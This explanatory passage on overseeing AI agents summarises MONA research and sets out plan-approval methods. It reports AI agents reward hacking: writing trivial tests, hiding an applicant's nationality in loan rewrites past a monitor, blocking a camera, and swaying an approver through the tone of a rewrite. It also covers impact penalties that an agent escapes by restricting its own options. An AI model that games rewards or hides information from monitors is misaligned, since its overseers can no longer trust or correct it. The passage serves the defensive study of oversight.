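Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with this problem during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for an action according to all the rewards that follow. It can therefore learn *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way its designers wouldn't want, and it can spread the hack over several steps that look innocent on their own. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action to maximise only

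r + A,

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the results.

In receding-horizon control terms, this is a one-step window with the overseer's judgement in place of a terminal cost. An agent that always counts only the next step also fails the test for time-consistent discounting, but here that is deliberate. The agent gains nothing now by preparing a reward it would collect later, so training gives it no reason to set up a hack in advance.

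Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Two of them, a programming task and a loan task, used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. The third was a small simulated grid.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very easy tests, and poor programs | Better programs, as judged by independent tests |
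| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the new version | A rewrite that hid the nationality in its wording, and decisions based on it | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes | Pushing in one box |

In the loan data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, without triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. In one example, its rewrite described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained agent's performance fell sharply,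 while the MONA agent's didn't change.

In one run, the monitor's penalty was accidentally reversed so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information. The monitor therefore doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. This is a bigger problem for someone who approves written plans than evasion would be, because text can carry information that its reader doesn't notice even when the agent has no penalty to avoid.

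Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of the rewrite, and nationality affected the decisions again. The safest alternative they describe is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. Under a looser standard, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, and they expect this standard to be right more often.

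MONA almost always earns less of the reward that the designers measure. Farquhar and colleagues say it would probably rule out moves like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Giving up such moves would be a real loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. In the programming task, MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs, because the measure was faulty.

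The method doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. An agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or mislead the overseer about its proposed action. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. In the grid task, the agent was more likely to block the camera when it optimised over more steps, but it needed to optimise over more steps to do the task well when the overseer's estimates were noisy. Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, since people could still detect and correct most of those systems' reward hacking.

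### Approving a plan with the conditions for leaving it

Instead of checking every action, the overseer can approve a plan together with the events that should interrupt it. For the database agent, the conditions might be these:

| What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The copy matches the original | Continues with the plan |
| Up to 0.1% of the records differ | Copies those records once more and repeats the check |
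| More than 0.1% differ, or some still differ after the second copy | Keeps the old database, stops and asks |
| Copying takes more than twice as long as expected | Pauses and asks |
| Anything else that the plan doesn't cover | Takes no irreversible action and asks |

An overseer can approve a policy that is short enough to read and has a catch-all for situations nobody thought of. This takes less attention than approving each step. If a task has 20 actions and each takes a minute to approve, approving them all takes 20 minutes. If reading the policy takes eight minutes, and one task in ten needs a further five-minute decision, the average is 8.5 minutes per task.

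Where possible, something other than the agent should check the conditions, because an agent that gains from finishing the task may be too quick to decide that a copy matches.

When the agent has to leave the plan, a repaired plan is easier to approve than a new one because the overseer needs to read only the changes. Fox and colleagues found that their repair method stayed closer to the original plan than replanning from scratch did, and could also produce plans more efficiently. Saetti and Scala's method finds the closest possible plan by having an ordinary planner minimize a total penalty, with 1 added for each action the new plan drops or adds and 0 for each action it keeps. But if the agent left the plan because the whole approach was dangerous, staying close to it would be a mistake.

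### Penalties that an agent can escape early

Nobody can list every harmful event in advance, so some designers add an *impact penalty* to the objective to discourage side effects in general. One kind penalizes the agent at each step for changing how well it could pursue some other goal.

Stuart Armstrong points out that such penalties can be time-inconsistent. In his example, a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button, and the penalty depends on changes in how quickly it could reach a red one. The short route to the blue button changes this more than a long detour does. But if the robot can first block itself from moving south for long enough, it incurs a single penalty and can then take the short route without incurring another.

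Suppose the reward is 10, the penalties on the short route add up to 6, and the single penalty for blocking itself is 2. The robot then gets 4 by walking straight to the blue button and 8 by blocking itself first.

The robot never planned to go south, and it gives up that option solely to change the comparison that sets its penalty. Like Strotz's precommitter, it accepts a loss to remove its own later options, which a time-consistent agent wouldn't do in a problem like this one. An overseer who saw this step in a plan could easily mistake it for a precaution.

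Armstrong traced the inconsistency to penalties that depend on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world is an ordinary reward, so it gives the agent no reason to restrict its later choices. This may not solve the problem in practice, because instead of removing the action of going south, the robot could put itself in a state where trying to go south has no effect.

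### Stopping an agent partway

Whatever the overseer has approved, they may still need to stop the agent mid-task. If an order to halt takes 30 seconds to take effect, an agent that acts every two seconds could take 15 more actions in that time. A stop button therefore can't replace advance approval for irreversible actions.

Stopping can also do damage. If someone stops the database agent halfway through switching the website to the new database, some customers may see the new records and others the old ones. The agent needs a safe way to stop from every point in the plan, just as the cart needed enough track to brake before the wall. Until it deletes the old database, the agent can point the website back to it, so the overseer should be sure the copy is sound before the deletion.

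A developer may also want agents to fail at a task rather than get around a rule, and has to score them accordingly. Suppose 5 tasks in 100 can't be completed without breaking a rule. An agent that follows the rules can complete at most 95, while one that breaks them can complete all 100. A developer who rewards only completed tasks would be training agents to break the rules.

### A checklist for approving a plan

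1. *Does each action have a clear purpose?* If not, ask what later action it is preparing for. Reject it if the explanation depends on steps that aren't in the plan.

2. *Which actions can't be undone?* List what must happen before each one, and have separate software refuse the action until it has.

3. *What is most likely to go wrong at each step, and what will the agent do then?* The plan should cover at least the likely failures and have a catch-all for the rest.

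4. *When will the agent replan, and what can it change without asking?* It might be free to change the order in which it copies records, for example, but not which ones it deletes.

5. *Could an outsider have written anything the agent will read?* If so, fix the recipients, amounts and destinations before the agent reads it, and make sure every branch is acceptable.

6. *Does the plan give the agent new permissions, switch off a monitor or remove any options, including the agent's own?* Ask for a reason even if the step looks like a precaution.

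7. *Where can someone stop the agent, and what state would that leave things in?* Find out how many more actions it could take before the order reaches it.

8. *Has this agent kept to similar plans before?* A good record with four-step plans is weak evidence about a plan with ten steps.

9. *What will the overseer monitor after approving the plan?* Decide in advance which departures the agent should report afterwards and which should stop it at once.

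If some of these questions have no good answer, the overseer can still approve the part of the plan before the first irreversible action.
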